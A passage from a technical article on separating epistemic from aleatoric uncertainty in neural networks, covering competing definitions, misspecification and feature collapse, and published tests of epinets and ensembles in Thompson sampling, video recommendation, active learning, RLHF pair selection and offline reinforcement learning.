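In the middle row, the learner knows that the caption determines the label but not which caption goes with which animal. Adding the caption as an input turns the noise into ignorance, which labels then remove.

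*JUCAL* (2026), which proposes calibrating both kinds of uncertainty together, calls this reformulating the problem. In *Trust Me, I Know the Way*, Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann (2025) still count uncertainty from omitted variables as aleatoric, since unlimited data on the original inputs would not remove it. The two descriptions are compatible because the split depends on the inputs, as in the earlier coin toss. A high aleatoric estimate is therefore a reason to stop collecting labels, though measuring other variables might still reduce the uncertainty.

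### Ignorance that more of the same data cannot remove

The chalk drawings from earlier show how the other half of the reading fails. A network may learn nothing about chalk drawings from ink drawings, however many it trains on. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) builds a general argument on cases like this.

Young's definitions start with a hidden fact that governs the labels, a source of training examples and an input whose label we want to predict. The epistemic uncertainty, E, is the mutual information between the hidden fact and that label. How far E can fall depends on which ways of collecting data are available. Write E_same for the lowest value that unlimited further examples from the same source can reach, and E_wider for the lowest value once other sources are allowed too. Young then divides the total uncertainty into three parts:

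- aleatoric uncertainty, which remains even for someone who knows the hidden fact;
- sample-reducible epistemic uncertainty, E − E_same, which more of the same data removes;
- mechanism-reducible epistemic uncertainty, E_same − E_wider, which only a different kind of data removes.

In Young's main example, the input is either 0 or 1, and each label is a coin toss. At input 0, the coin is fair. At input 1, a hidden fact decides whether the probability of heads is 0.9 or 0.1, and the two cases are equally likely. All the training examples have input 0, so their labels don't depend on the hidden fact. In terms of drawings, people split evenly over ink drawings, while either 90% or 10% would call a given chalk drawing a rabbit.

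For the chalk drawing, the aleatoric part is 0.325 nats and the epistemic part 0.368. Calculating the average effect of new labels gives:

| New data | Epistemic part for the chalk drawing (nats) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.368 |
| A million ink labels | 0.368 |
| One chalk label | 0.146 |
| Two chalk labels | 0.083 |
| Three chalk labels | 0.041 |

All of the ignorance is mechanism-reducible. Young concludes that two common definitions of epistemic uncertainty contradict each other: mutual information, and whatever vanishes as training data grow. If the chalk labels had no noise, all of the uncertainty would be epistemic under the first definition but aleatoric under the second, even though a single chalk label would remove it.

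One reply is that few people mean the definition so literally, and that "reducible" means reducible by some data or other. Young accepts this weaker reading but points out that reducibility then depends on how one collects the data. Young also argues that researchers rely on the stronger reading in practice. For example, they test an estimator by checking that its epistemic uncertainty shrinks as the training set grows, and a perfect estimator would fail that test on the chalk drawings.

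Real datasets rarely exclude a kind of input entirely. If one drawing in 1,000 were chalk, ordinary collection would eventually settle the question, but 500 new drawings would still have a 61% chance of containing no chalk drawings. Young proves that the number of examples needed grows in inverse proportion to the share of useful ones.

Fellaji, Pennerath and colleagues (2024) prove in *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty* that more data of the same kind cannot raise the expected mutual information for an exact Bayesian learner, provided the labels are independent once we know the right version of the model. But a single surprising label can raise the epistemic part. After one "rabbit" label for the chalk drawing, it is 0.146 nats. A second "rabbit" would lower it to 0.021, while a "duck" would return it to 0.368.

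Young claims that ordinary data can raise the epistemic part even on average, and reports simulations in which it rose from 0.0115 to 0.0145 nats as the number of examples grew from 2 to 32. The hidden fact in those simulations was only the strength of an unknown curve outside the training range, so the labels stayed correlated even for someone who knew that strength. Young's definition of the problem rules out such correlations. The coin example doesn't depend on them, so this objection doesn't undermine the three-way division.

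### What sets the spread where there are no data?

Young also tested whether ensembles detect this kind of ignorance, using eight small networks trained on the coin problem. The hidden fact varied at random, so the best single prediction at input 1 was 0.5, and every network learned it. The ensemble's estimate of the epistemic part fell from 0.231 nats early in training to 0.00035 at the end, while the true value stayed at 0.368.

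This result applies to networks that learn from many simulated problems, because their training directly rewards the hedged answer. An epinet trained only on ink drawings gets no labels that would move its predictions for chalk drawings towards 0.5, so those predictions can still partly reflect its prior.

The size of what survives is another matter. For linear models with more weights than examples, Young proves that an ensemble's variance at an unfamiliar input is

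α² × c,

while the correct Bayesian variance is

τ² × c.

Here α is the scale of the random starting weights, τ is the scale of the true weights before any data arrive, and c measures how much of the input lies in directions that the examples don't cover. If α is twice τ, the ensemble overstates its variance fourfold. In a test with 60 weights, 20 examples and 256 ensemble members, the formula's median error was 1.9%.

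An epinet's prior scale has much the same role. The epinet's predictions may vary for chalk drawings because the style is unfamiliar, but the developer's choice of scale largely determines how much they vary. More ink drawings cannot show whether that choice was right. The epinet also produces a single number for epistemic uncertainty, which doesn't distinguish a style that is rare in the training data from one that is absent.

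### When every version is wrong in the same way

A model is misspecified if no setting of its parameters matches the process that produced the data. Its versions can then converge on the same wrong answer, so their spread goes to zero while the error remains. The convergence theorem of Guilhoto and colleagues excludes this case by assuming that some setting matches that process.

The position paper *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) illustrates the problem with a straight line fitted to curved data. Suppose the outcome is exactly x², with no noise, and x is spread evenly between −1 and 1. The best straight line is flat, at a height of 1/3. With 1,000 examples, a standard Bayesian analysis of the line gives an epistemic standard deviation of about 0.009 at x = 0, but the prediction there is wrong by 0.333. The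 analysis treats the line's errors as noise with a standard deviation of 0.30. More examples would shrink the epistemic standard deviation further but leave the prediction error and the noise estimate unchanged.

Alamri and colleagues derive the same result for a general class of losses. If unlimited data lead a learner to the best model in its class, different versions of the learner stop disagreeing, but the gap between that model and reality remains.

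Researchers disagree about what to call this gap. According to Kirchhof and colleagues, some count it as aleatoric because no amount of data would remove it from a straight-line model, while others count it as epistemic because switching to a curved model would remove it. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) side with the second group in *Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation Methods Are Fundamentally Incomplete*. They argue that methods that ignore this bias overestimate aleatoric uncertainty and underestimate epistemic uncertainty, as happens with the line. They add that existing methods capture only some of the sources of variation between trained models, and that these sources differ by method.

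Versions can also agree on a wrong answer when the model is flexible enough but the training data contain a shortcut. If every rabbit in the training set is on yellow paper and every duck on white, all the versions may learn to classify by paper colour. Given a duck on yellow paper, they would then assign high confidence to the label "rabbit".

Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann trained ensembles of three networks to sort handwritten digits from 1 to 9 into three classes, sometimes colouring the images by class so that the networks could use colour as a shortcut. They then tested the networks on zeros, which were absent from the training data. After training with a strong colour shortcut, the members often gave confident but conflicting answers, so the least certain predictions had nearly maximal mutual information. Without the shortcut, full disagreement was rare, although the zeros were just as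 new. When the shortcut was a single coloured pixel in every training image, the members disagreed at first but began to agree again later in training. Disagreement therefore depended on what the networks had learned to look for, as well as on how unfamiliar the images were.

### What a frozen base network cannot distinguish

An epinet on a frozen base can be misspecified even if the base is very large, because most of the epinet receives only the base's features, and those may leave out a distinction that matters. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, describes feature collapse, in which a network's internal representations become increasingly similar during training, leading to overconfident predictions.

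If a chalk drawing gets exactly the same features as a familiar ink drawing, versions of the network that agree about the ink drawing also agree about the chalk one. Only a prior on the raw picture can separate the two drawings.

The two-value index from the training section shows how such a prior works. Suppose the prior on the pixels adds 2z to the rabbit logit for ink and −z for chalk, and people split evenly over ink drawings. Training teaches the learnable network to add −2z for ink. Since the features are the same, it adds −2z for chalk too, which leaves −3z:

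| Prior | P(rabbit) for ink, either z | P(rabbit) for chalk, z = 1 | P(rabbit) for chalk, z = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On features only | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| On pixels | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

With D index components and complete cancellation for ink, the variance of the chalk logit across z is

(p₁(chalk) − p₁(ink))² + … + (p_D(chalk) − p_D(ink))²,

where pᵢ is the output of the i-th small prior network, including its scale. The disagreement therefore depends on how differently these random networks respond to the two pictures. The crude networks in the ImageNet design may miss a subtle difference, even if it changes the label.

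A prior on the pixels can also create false ignorance. Suppose the training set also includes equally many chalk drawings, and people split evenly over those too. Cancelling the prior would require a correction of −2z for ink and +z for chalk, but the learnable network receives identical features for both, so it can apply only one correction. The best compromise, −0.5z, leaves the versions at 0.82 and 0.18 for both styles, no matter how many labels are added. The Neural Testbed design avoids this problem because its learnable network also receives the raw input, unlike the one in the ImageNet design.

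The split is most misleading if everybody calls the ink drawings rabbits and the chalk drawings ducks, but the base gives both styles identical features. With equal numbers of each and no prior on the pixels, every version settles on a probability of 0.5 for both styles. The epinet's noise estimate is then 0.693 nats, although the labels contain no noise. More labels for either style would not help, but retraining the base so that its features distinguish the styles would.

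Young's division classifies uncertainty by the data that would remove it, so it doesn't cover this kind of ignorance. Alamri and colleagues include it by separating the effects of limited data, imperfect training and a restricted model class, so a developer can ask which of these to change.

These conclusions follow from the epinet's equations, but how often features collapse this completely has to be measured. Partial collapse would have a weaker effect.

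### Do epistemic estimates shrink as models grow?

Fellaji and colleagues tested ensembles, dropout and evidential networks, and found that larger models had lower average mutual information on test data at every training-set size they tried. One might expect the opposite, because a more flexible model can fit the same data in more ways, so its versions should disagree more. Neither label smoothing nor a penalty on overconfidence fixed this. More training data usually lowered mutual information, as expected, but with some clear exceptions.

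They blame poor approximations of the Bayesian posterior rather than mutual information itself. To fix this, they add a term to an ensemble's loss that is designed to make epistemic uncertainty as large as possible when there are no data. This restored both expected trends without making the ensembles less accurate or less well calibrated. An epinet's prior network has a similar aim but works differently.

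The expectation about model size is less secure than the one about data. For mutual information, Fellaji and colleagues can prove it only as an average over smaller models nested in the larger one, and they say this average is hard to interpret. An estimate that falls as the model grows is therefore a warning sign, but it doesn't prove an error.

Fellaji and Pennerath had reported a similar loss of epistemic uncertainty in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole* (2024) but had not determined the cause. Kirsch reproduced their result on handwritten digits with ensembles of ten networks. As the networks got wider, mutual information fell on both familiar and unfamiliar images, while accuracy stayed about the same. The estimates still ranked inputs well, and detection of unfamiliar clothing images improved slightly. Kirsch reports that Fellaji and Pennerath saw detection get much worse for networks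 trained on CIFAR-10.

Kirsch's proposed explanation starts with ensembles of ensembles. Suppose half of all possible networks give "rabbit" a probability of 0.9 and half give it 0.1. The mutual information between single networks and the label is 0.368 nats. If we average the networks in random groups of 12 and compare the groups, it falls to about 0.027 nats. The other 0.341 nats are now within the groups, so comparing group averages misses them. When Kirsch divided 24 image classifiers into groups in this way, larger groups had lower mutual information on unfamiliar pictures and were worse at detecting them.

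A wide network may do something similar internally by averaging over many units. Kirsch supports this idea by extracting ten subnetworks from one wide network and recovering nearly as much mutual information as in an ensemble of ten separately trained networks. Results with large pretrained image classifiers were mixed, and Kirsch says the experiments do not establish the mechanism.

Kirsch also suggests a link with the theory of infinitely wide networks. He writes that all random initializations of such networks lead to the same function. That is true only if the networks compute the same function before training. Otherwise, their initial differences can persist away from the training data, and Zanger and colleagues' result about random networks relies on this remaining variance.

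These three studies did not test epinets. Kirsch's explanation does not directly apply to them, because all of an epinet's versions share one base and differ only through the small networks. A larger base could still lower the mutual information by making predictions more confident, through the softmax effect described earlier.

### Is the distinction worth keeping?

Some researchers conclude from such problems that the two categories are inadequate. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* argues that people use two words for too many things, including the spread of the real labels, a model's uncertainty, its accuracy and how its uncertainty would change with more data. Bickford Smith and colleagues propose to start from a loss, a learning method and a policy for gathering data. The reducible uncertainty is then

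current uncertainty − expected uncertainty after unlimited data under that policy.

For the chalk drawing, this reduction is zero if the policy is to collect ink drawings and 0.368 nats if it is to collect chalk ones. Nobody has unlimited data, so they recommend estimating the reduction from a realistic amount. For example, one chalk label would remove an expected 0.222 nats.

They also grant that the distinction has "clear utility" for seeking new data. In their active-learning experiments, choosing inputs by mutual information led to better predictions than choosing them by total entropy, even though total entropy was usually closer to the actual long-run fall in uncertainty. They attribute this to mutual information better tracking how much the next label will reveal about the model's parameters. Mutual information can therefore help choose which input to label next, even if it doesn't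 accurately measure everything the model could learn.

Kirchhof and colleagues object that the published definitions contradict one another and that the categories fail in conversation. If someone asks a chatbot when the first Harry Potter film came out, the answer depends on the country. The uncertainty looks aleatoric if the chatbot has only the question. But the chatbot can ask which country the person means, so the uncertainty is reducible, much like that from the missing caption. They draw on an older argument from engineering that modellers use the labels only to tell others which uncertainties they intend to reduce.

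They still want to keep the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic", however, because they accept that the terms convey the rough purpose of a method. They also accept that the distinction matters in training, especially for choosing which examples to label. They ask researchers to state which definition they use and what the estimate is for.

Sale, Kotelevskii, Panov and Hüllermeier defend the distinction in *The Aleatoric-Epistemic Dichotomy of Uncertainty is Meaningful and Indispensable for Machine Learning* (2026). According to Alamri and colleagues' summary, they attribute its alleged failures to flaws in particular mathematical frameworks. The caption example fits this defence, because the categories work as intended once the inputs are listed. So does the straight line, where the formula puts an error that a better model would remove in the wrong category. The chalk drawings are a harder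 case, because mutual information correctly classifies that uncertainty as ignorance, but a developer who responded by collecting more ink drawings would learn nothing about chalk.

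## Does an epinet lead to better decisions in practice?

In most published tests, programs that chose actions or labels with an epinet or a closely related method did better than programs that ignored uncertainty. Some of these choices tolerate larger errors than the calibration tests described earlier, because picking the best option from a list only requires estimates in the right order. But the gains don't always come from separating ignorance from noise. Several studies changed other things at the same time, or got almost the same gain from a simpler rule.

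### Acting on one draw of the index

Thompson sampling, a method from 1933, balances trying unfamiliar actions against repeating ones that work. With an epinet, the program draws one value of the index z, acts as if that version of the predictor were right, and trains on the result before drawing a new z. If an action is best under 10% of z values, the program tries it about 10% of the time. As data accumulate and the versions' predictions come to agree, the program settles on one action.

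*Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* illustrates the method with a set of actions that all have the same marginal predictions. All but one are known to give a reward of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. The last either always gives 1 or always gives 0, with equal probability. Suppose there are 1,000 actions. The unknown action always gives 1 in half of the versions, so Thompson sampling soon tries it, and the total expected loss compared with perfect knowledge is only 0.5. A program that uses only the marginal predictions has to pick at random among 1,000 tied actions, so it needs about 1,000 tries to find the unknown one, and its expected loss is about 250.

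The paper's larger test also had 1,000 actions, each described by 100 numbers. A hidden random network determined each action's chance of giving a reward of 1 rather than 0. Over 50,000 choices, repeated with 30 random seeds, the epinet lost less reward than any other method, including large ensembles that needed far more computation. Across methods and seeds, performance correlated at 0.73 with the quality of joint predictions on the Neural Testbed, but at −0.01 with the quality of marginal ones. Some of the correlation with joint predictions is unsurprising, since the same kind of network generates the Testbed's data.

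The researchers therefore repeated the comparison on bsuite, a collection of small reinforcement-learning problems that test specific abilities and do not come from random networks. Actions in these problems can have delayed consequences, so the program keeps the same z for a whole episode. Suppose a reward requires 20 correct choices in a row between two actions. A program choosing at random would find it about once in a million episodes. If the program keeps one z, and that z gives a version of the network that overrates the end of the route, it can keep going until it gets there. Drawing a new z at every step could send it back and forth instead.

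On bsuite, too, methods with better joint predictions tended to perform better. The epinet performed about as well as large ensembles with random priors, again with much less computation. Only these two methods consistently solved the large versions of DeepSea, a task that tests exploration. Ordinary ensembles and dropout behaved much like a single network, so having several versions of the network was not enough without the priors.

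To set the priors' scale, the researchers let the program act at random for 100 steps, then rescaled the priors' outputs to have mean 0 and variance 1. This is a practical way to choose a scale without repeated labels, but it doesn't account for the size of the rewards. That may be why the epinet handled changes in reward size less well than other methods did.

### Recommending new videos

*Epinet for Content Cold Start* (Jeon, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) tried Thompson sampling on Facebook Reels, Meta's short-video service. A recommender with a single estimate for each video may never show a new video that it underrates, and so never collect the data to correct the mistake. Evidence also arrives slowly, because only about 1% of recommended videos get a like.

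The system draws one z with five components, scores the available new videos for a user using that z, and proposes the best. A separate ranking system then chooses among these proposals and those from other sources. The experiment lasted five days, with about 12 million users in each of two groups. It covered videos that had appeared on users' screens fewer than 10,000 times.

With the epinet, these videos appeared on screen 17% more often overall, and the increase was largest for the videos with the fewest previous appearances. Likes per appearance also rose most for those videos. Users watched more of the videos to the end, however often the videos had appeared before. A broader measure of watching time improved less clearly.

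The comparison doesn't isolate the epinet's contribution. The epinet group's system had an additional network, made up of the epinet and an ordinary network that predicted whether a user would watch. The control group's system had neither, so the ordinary network alone might have improved the recommendations. Jeon and colleagues could have tested this by giving both groups the additional network and fixing z at zero for one group.

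Both groups' models also trained every hour on a shared pool of data, only a tiny part of which came from the experiment. Jeon and colleagues argue that this mattered little because the model represented users in the two groups differently enough. If they are wrong, the control group also benefited from the epinet's exploration, and the epinet group learned less from its own. The experiment would then mostly measure the immediate effect of showing different videos rather than the long-term value of the information gained.

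### Choosing which examples to label

Active learning uses the same idea to choose which unlabelled inputs to label. The program requests labels for the inputs where its versions' predictions differ most, measured by mutual information or by the variance of the predicted probabilities across z.

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models via Epistemic Neural Networks*, Osband, Asghari and colleagues (2023) tested this on BERT, a language model with just over 100 million parameters, very small by current standards. They used eight text-classification tasks from the GLUE benchmark. In the largest, MNLI, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. At each training step, the program examined 40 random candidate examples and trained on the four with the highest priority.

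The baseline was BERT trained on random subsets of the data, from 1% to 100%. For each subset, the researchers chose the best learning rate, batch size and stopping point in hindsight. Averaged over the tasks, the epinet still matched the baseline's full-data performance with about half the labels. Its final performance was also better. Variance and mutual information worked equally well as measures of uncertainty.

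The method saves labels but not computation. By the earlier rule of thumb for how much computation gradients take, examining 40 candidates and training on four of them takes about four times as much computation per step as training on four random examples.

Two checks show that the choice of examples mattered more than the extra network. An epinet trained on random subsets was no more accurate than BERT alone. When the active-learning procedure selected examples at random, an epinet also did not match the baseline on MNLI after one pass through the data.

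It is less clear that the program needed to separate ignorance from noise. When ordinary BERT chose examples by the entropy of its predictions, or by the gap between its two most likely classes, it never reached the baseline's full-data accuracy on MNLI. Osband and colleagues suggest that these rules favour ambiguous examples. But both rules beat the baseline when they used the epinet's average prediction, although choosing by variance did better still. The researchers say this is because MNLI's labels are not noisy, so the inputs with the most total uncertainty are mostly those with the most epistemic uncertainty.

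These explanations conflict, because noise can't have held BERT back if there was hardly any. A simpler explanation is that the entropy of an epinet's average prediction already includes the disagreement between versions, while BERT's entropy does not. Adding that disagreement helped a lot, and subtracting the noise helped a little more.

A synthetic test in the same study, with 200 candidate examples and noisy labels, supports this account. Even with an epinet, choosing examples by entropy did significantly worse than choosing them by mutual information or variance. Separating the two kinds of uncertainty seems to matter more when labels are noisier.

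Ensembles and dropout also reduced the number of labels BERT needed, but they required more computation than the epinet. The ensemble result contradicted Gleave and Irving's 2022 conclusion that ensembles were not effective for this purpose in language models.

Later results with other languages were more modest. In *Enhancing BERT Fine-Tuning for Sentiment Analysis in Lower-Resourced Languages*, Kubík, Šuppa and Takáč (2025) trained BERT-type models to classify texts as positive or negative. They combined active learning with clustering, which groups similar texts, and with schedules that control how many examples the model uses in each pass. The table shows the best combination for each language. F1 is a score out of 100 that balances missed cases against false alarms.

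| Language | Baseline F1 | Best F1 with active learning | Share of labels used | Selection rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slovak | 70.98 | 71.83 | 99.1% | Entropy |
| Maltese | 82.08 | 86.10 | 72.4% | Mutual information |
| Icelandic | 77.89 | 80.06 | 93.4% | Entropy |
| Turkish | 91.06 | 92.16 | 81.9% | Mutual information |

The gains are probably somewhat inflated, because each comes from the best of many combinations, and each combination was trained only three times. The Maltese dataset has only 851 texts, about 170 of them for testing, so a gain of four points is about seven texts. The Slovak gain was not statistically significant.

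Averages over all the combinations are more informative. Models with an epinet improved on the baseline by 2.39%, and models without one by 1.89%. The selection rules hardly differed, with average gains of 2.32% for mutual information, 2.28% for entropy and 2.26% for variance. Even a rule that ignored the model's uncertainty and chose the texts furthest from the centre of their cluster gained 1.68% with 80% of the labels. In these tests, Kubík and colleagues got most of the benefit without separating ignorance from noise.

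### Choosing which responses to compare

Chatbot developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to write responses with higher predicted rewards. The comparisons are expensive, so a program that selects more informative pairs could save money.

*Efficient Exploration at Scale*, from Google DeepMind, describes the largest test of an ENN for this purpose. Both the language model and the reward model start from a version of Gemma with 9 billion parameters. For each prompt, the program proceeds as follows:

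1. The language model writes 16 responses.
2. For each of the 120 possible pairs, 100 versions of the reward model predict the probability that a person would prefer one response to the other.
3. The program requests a comparison of the pair for which these probabilities vary most.
4. The answers to a batch of 64 such requests update the reward model and then the language model.

This is the epistemic variance from the earlier formula, so the program skips a pair that every version rates at 50% and requests feedback on one that the versions rate differently.

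The variance also depends on how closely the two rewards vary together across versions. In one of the paper's examples, the prompt asks whether a comment is positive or negative. The pair with the lowest variance is "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." The versions may disagree about how good that answer is, but each gives the two wordings nearly the same reward. The pair with the highest variance is "positive" and "Neutral."

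The 100 versions come from the 100 pairs of prior and trained networks mentioned earlier, which all take the reward model's features as input. This is an ensemble with random priors, so it is an ENN but not the original epinet. The team says the networks increase the parameter count by well under 5%, but with the stated layer widths the increase would be about 6% if every network received all 3,584 of Gemma 2's final features. Another network, the central head, gives a single reward estimate. Training it also updates the large model's weights, which stay fixed when the 100 trained networks learn from the same choices.

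After fewer than 20,000 choices, the resulting language model was as good as one trained offline on 200,000, as measured by win rate against the original model on 1,000 new prompts. The offline method collects all its comparisons from the original model's responses, then trains the reward model and finally the language model.

Uncertainty accounts for only part of this tenfold reduction. The team also tested an online method that updates both models continually but compares two randomly chosen responses from the 16, and it too did much better than offline training. Part of its success came from adding a small positive number to each training signal, which prevented the collapse that the team saw with earlier online methods. The full method with uncertainty did better still, but the paper shows that comparison only in a graph and doesn't state how many choices the online method alone would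 have needed.

A simulator, not people, made the comparisons. A larger reward model, based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback, scored each response, and the simulator chose between responses at random with probabilities set by those scores. The choices were therefore noisy, but the noise followed exactly the formula used in the smaller reward model. The same simulator also judged the final responses, so the language model could have improved its win rate by learning the simulator's quirks. Real people may be less consistent and may disagree with one another for reasons the formula doesn't capture.

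The team also projects that 1 million choices with its method would match 1 billion offline, a 1,000-fold saving. This figure comes from fitting each method's results with the curve

win rate = 1 − ½ × (n/a)^(−b),

where n is the number of choices and a and b are fitted constants. A billion is 5,000 times the 200,000 choices in the offline comparison. The formula also assumes that both methods would approach a 100% win rate with enough data. If the online method levelled off at 90%, for example, its advantage would eventually shrink. The tenfold saving is a measured result in simulation, while the 1,000-fold figure depends on the shape of the curve.

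### Which uncertainty estimates suit reward models?

*RewardUQ* (2026) compares four other ways to add uncertainty to a reward model: an ensemble of small networks on a fixed language model, an ensemble of LoRA corrections, dropout, and a Bayesian linear layer. The base models have 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The main score rises when a model is confident and right about which response people prefer, and falls when it is confident and wrong.

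The Bayesian linear layer scored highest in most settings, but the ensemble of small networks beat it when the training data came from UltraFeedback, one of three preference datasets. The choice of base model mattered more than the choice of method. The two methods that leave the language model unchanged did much better when that model had been trained on about 26 million preference pairs than when it was a general-purpose model. This fits the earlier point about frozen features, since a small network can only use distinctions that the base model has learned to make.

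These results don't settle whether the DeepMind team chose a good design. The small networks in *RewardUQ* had no fixed priors, and the study didn't include an epinet or use the estimates to train a language model. *RewardUQ* also computes an uncertainty range for each response separately, which ignores how the rewards of two responses vary together. Suppose one version of the reward model gives two responses rewards of 5 and 4, and another gives them 1 and 0. Both versions predict a 73% preference for the first response, but the separate ranges overlap widely, so the score counts the prediction as unconfident.

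The researchers partly address this problem by penalising rewards far from zero during training. Adding a constant to all of one version's rewards doesn't change its predicted preferences, so without the penalty the versions' rewards could drift apart for reasons unrelated to ignorance. The DeepMind method avoids the problem by measuring the variance of the preference itself.

In all these language tests, the uncertainty estimates apply to the network that judges text, not the one that writes it. Extending them to text generation is harder. Osband and colleagues point out that the next word may be uncertain because it gives the result of a die roll, or because the model hasn't trained enough to work it out from the preceding text. Versions of a language model may also agree about the facts but disagree about wording, as with "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." High disagreement about the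 next word would then be a poor warning of a false statement. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* leaves uncertainty about the language model itself to future work.

### Avoiding actions that the data do not cover

In offline reinforcement learning, the program learns from a fixed record of past behaviour and can't try anything new. It therefore uses uncertainty to avoid poorly known actions rather than to seek them out. A common method, SAC-N, trains an ensemble to estimate each action's value and uses the lowest estimate. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* instead uses the estimates for all actions together.

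Suppose a policy chooses equally often between two actions, each with an average estimated value of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 across z. If we subtract one standard deviation from each action separately, the policy's cautious value is 8. But if the two estimates vary independently, the standard deviation of their average is 1.41, so the cautious value is 8.59. If one estimate rises whenever the other falls by the same amount, their average is 10 for every z, so the cautious value is also 10. Treating the actions separately makes the program too cautious in both cases.

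The paper tests this idea with ensembles and with epinets. These are the average scores for landing a simulated spacecraft, on a scale where 100 matches a reference policy:

| Method | 1,000 recorded steps | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-N, actions treated separately | 69 | 93 | 98 |
| Ensemble, actions treated together | 97 | 101 | 104 |
| Epinet with sampled indices, actions treated together | 97 | 100 | 107 |
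| Epinet with exact formula, actions treated together | 97 | 102 | 106 |

With 1,000 steps, an ensemble did as well as an epinet, so the whole gain of 28 points came from treating the actions together. With 100,000 steps, the epinets had a small advantage. On the easier task of balancing a pole on a cart, the joint methods scored 77 to 79 with 1,000 steps, and SAC-N scored 76. The policies that produced the data averaged 90, so copying them would have been better than using any of these methods. With 10,000 steps, both epinets reached 100.

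The epinet with the exact formula was also among the three best methods on each of five Atari games. Its main advantage over an ensemble seems to be that it needs less computation, not that it makes better decisions.

### When does the split itself matter?

The value of separating ignorance from noise depends on how many inputs are noisy. Suppose a program has to choose which drawings to label, and its average prediction is 0.5 for all of them. If people disagree about half of the drawings and the rest are clear but unfamiliar, choosing by entropy wastes half of the labels, but if people disagree about only 5%, it wastes one label in 20. Choosing by mutual information would avoid the waste in both cases, but would save few labels in the second. This is consistent with epistemic rules having a large advantage on noisy synthetic data and a small one on the language tasks.

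Thompson sampling is more sensitive to mistakes in separating ignorance from noise. Suppose one action is known to succeed 60% of the time. Another succeeds 50% of the time, but half of an epinet's versions estimate 30% and half estimate 70%, however much data they are trained on. The program would keep choosing the worse action half the time. Over 50,000 choices, it would lose an average of 2,500 successes, whereas the loss would stop growing if the versions converged on 50%. This is a real concern because the epinet's epistemic variance rose when it should have fallen in the added-noise experiment described earlier. In the 1,000-action test, the researchers reduced the weight decay in proportion to the amount of data, which helps the learnable network cancel the prior.

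The absolute size of the disagreement matters here too. Doubling it would make Thompson sampling explore more and offline learning more cautious. It would have much less effect on programs that only rank candidates, such as those that choose texts to label or responses to compare. An epinet whose disagreement is too small by a similar factor everywhere could still rank candidates well.

It is not clear how much the trained networks in the DeepMind reward model contribute beyond selecting dissimilar responses. The paper's example pairs come from a reward model that had not yet been trained on any choices. Its 100 versions were random functions of Gemma's features, so their disagreement reflected only how differently Gemma represented the two responses, yet this was enough to pick out "positive" and "Neutral." With training, the versions should come to agree on preferences that the data have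 settled, whereas a simple measure of difference between responses would not take those data into account. The team could measure this benefit by comparing its method with one that always picks the two most dissimilar responses.
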